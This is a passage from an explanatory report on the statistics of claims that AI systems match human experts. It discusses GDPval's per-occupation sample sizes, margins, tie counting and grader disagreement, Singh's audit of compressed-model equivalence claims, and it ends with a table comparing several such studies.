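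All of these intervals treat the five endoscopists as fixed, so the comparison is only with these five specialists at one hospital, who had each diagnosed more than 300 of these cancers. A claim about such specialists in general would need a wider interval.

### GDPval, occupation by occupation

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) introduced an OpenAI benchmark of professional work in 44 occupations, which seems well suited to a claim about every subtask. Experienced professionals supplied tasks from their own jobs, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a slide deck. Other experts in the same occupation then compared an AI's work with a human expert's, without being told which was which.

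Claude Opus 4.1, the best model that Patwardhan and colleagues tested, matched or beat the human's work in 47.6% of comparisons. They conclude that the best models were approaching experts in quality. They don't claim parity in every occupation, and report that all the models did poorly in some.

Results also varied by file type. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) lists Claude Opus 4.1's win rate as 48% on PowerPoint files but 14% on plain text.

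These models are now more than a year old, and later ones are much more capable. OpenAI did not include a GDPval score when it announced GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 EconoTimes article. In a different, more recent test of professional work, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of capabilities, met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

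GDPval's main problem for a claim about every occupation is its small number of tasks, which better models wouldn't solve. The full set has 30 tasks per occupation and the public set has five. For each model, Patwardhan and colleagues had three experts grade each of three attempts at every public task. This gives nine comparisons per task and 45 per occupation, but those 45 still cover only five tasks.

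Suppose parity means winning half the comparisons, with ties counted as half a win, and the margin is 10 points. Claiming that the model is no worse than humans then requires evidence that its true win rate is above 40%. Suppose also that its chance of winning has a standard deviation of 30 points across tasks.

| Data for one occupation | Observed win rate needed to pass |
|---|---|
| 5 tasks, 45 comparisons treated as independent | 52% |
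| 5 tasks, 9 comparisons each, analysed correctly | 71% |
| 30 tasks, 9 comparisons each, analysed correctly | 50% |

With five tasks per occupation, a model has to be far better than the experts to show that it is no worse. With 30, a model exactly as good as the experts would pass in any one occupation about half the time, and would almost never pass in all 44. It would need about 190 tasks per occupation to have an 80% chance of passing in all 44. Experts needed over an hour on average for each comparison in the public set, so a test of that size would be very expensive.

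The result also depends on how ties are counted. Epoch AI notes that the public leaderboard reports both a win rate and a rate of wins plus ties. If a model and an expert are equally good and tie 10% of the time, the model's win rate is 45%, which makes it look worse than the expert, and its rate of wins plus ties is 55%, which makes it look better. Counting each tie as half a win gives 50%.

Disagreement between graders makes any real gap between the model and humans look smaller. Two experts agreed on 71% of comparisons. If each comparison has a right answer and graders make independent mistakes, each grader is right about 82% of the time. A model whose work is truly better than the human's on 30% of tasks would then win about 37% of comparisons, so a gap of 20 points from parity would be measured as about 13. Using more graders per task would reduce this bias if the evaluator took their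 majority verdict, but not if the evaluator averaged their votes.

### Claims that one model matches another

An earlier section used Singh's work on compressed models for sample sizes. Singh also audited published claims that a compressed model is as good as the original. These claims compare models with models rather than with people, but they have the same logical form as claims of matching humans and are much cheaper to test.

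The audit covered research papers, model descriptions and software vendors' documents. Of 17 claims, 16 met the criteria, and none of the 16 stated a numerical margin in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible". The other six gave only measured results, such as the percentage of the original model's score that the compressed model kept. None of the sources released the item-by-item answers for these tasks, so outsiders could not run a paired test.

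Small samples were less of a problem. Singh had enough information to estimate how many items a 2-point margin would require for eleven of the claims, and ten of those had enough items. The eleventh had 1,838 items and needed an estimated 2,010, but it would have had enough if the discordance rate were slightly lower. As explained earlier, these estimates are too low for a true equivalence test, so fewer than ten claims may have had enough items. Singh does not call any of the claims false.

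Singh tested a larger collection of 1,707 comparisons against a margin of 2 points. Among community-made compressed models from around 2023, 4.9% of comparisons showed equivalence, 26.5% showed a significant difference, and 69% supported neither conclusion. Newer compressed models from a single vendor changed fewer answers, and 17.2% of their comparisons showed equivalence, but 78% were still unresolved.

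Scoring rules can matter more than any of this. In one of Singh's checks, changing only the rule for extracting the final answer from a model's output raised its score on school mathematics problems from 23.2% to 56.6%. Evaluators comparing an AI with people need to set such rules and the margin beforehand.

### The studies side by side

The last column says whether the published data support a claim that the AI matches humans on every subtask.

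| Study | Subtasks | Data per subtask | Human reference | Margin | Match on every subtask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doria and colleagues | 2 programs | 5 attempts at one program | top 10 of 48 people on each program | 1 point out of 7 | yes for three models, on these two programs only |
| CheXNeXt | 14 conditions | the same 420 X-rays | 9 radiologists | none | no, significantly worse on three |
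| Arzamasov and colleagues | 3 types of image | 90 to 162 cases | median rating of several radiologists | none | no, clearly worse on fluorography |
| Tani and colleagues | 3 locations, as a secondary analysis | 39 to 102 lesions | 5 specialist endoscopists | 10 points | not shown, inconclusive at all three |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | 44 occupations | 5 public tasks | an expert's work on each task | none | no, all models were weak in some |
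| Singh | 16 separate claims | varies | none, the standard is the original model | none stated in advance | not applicable |
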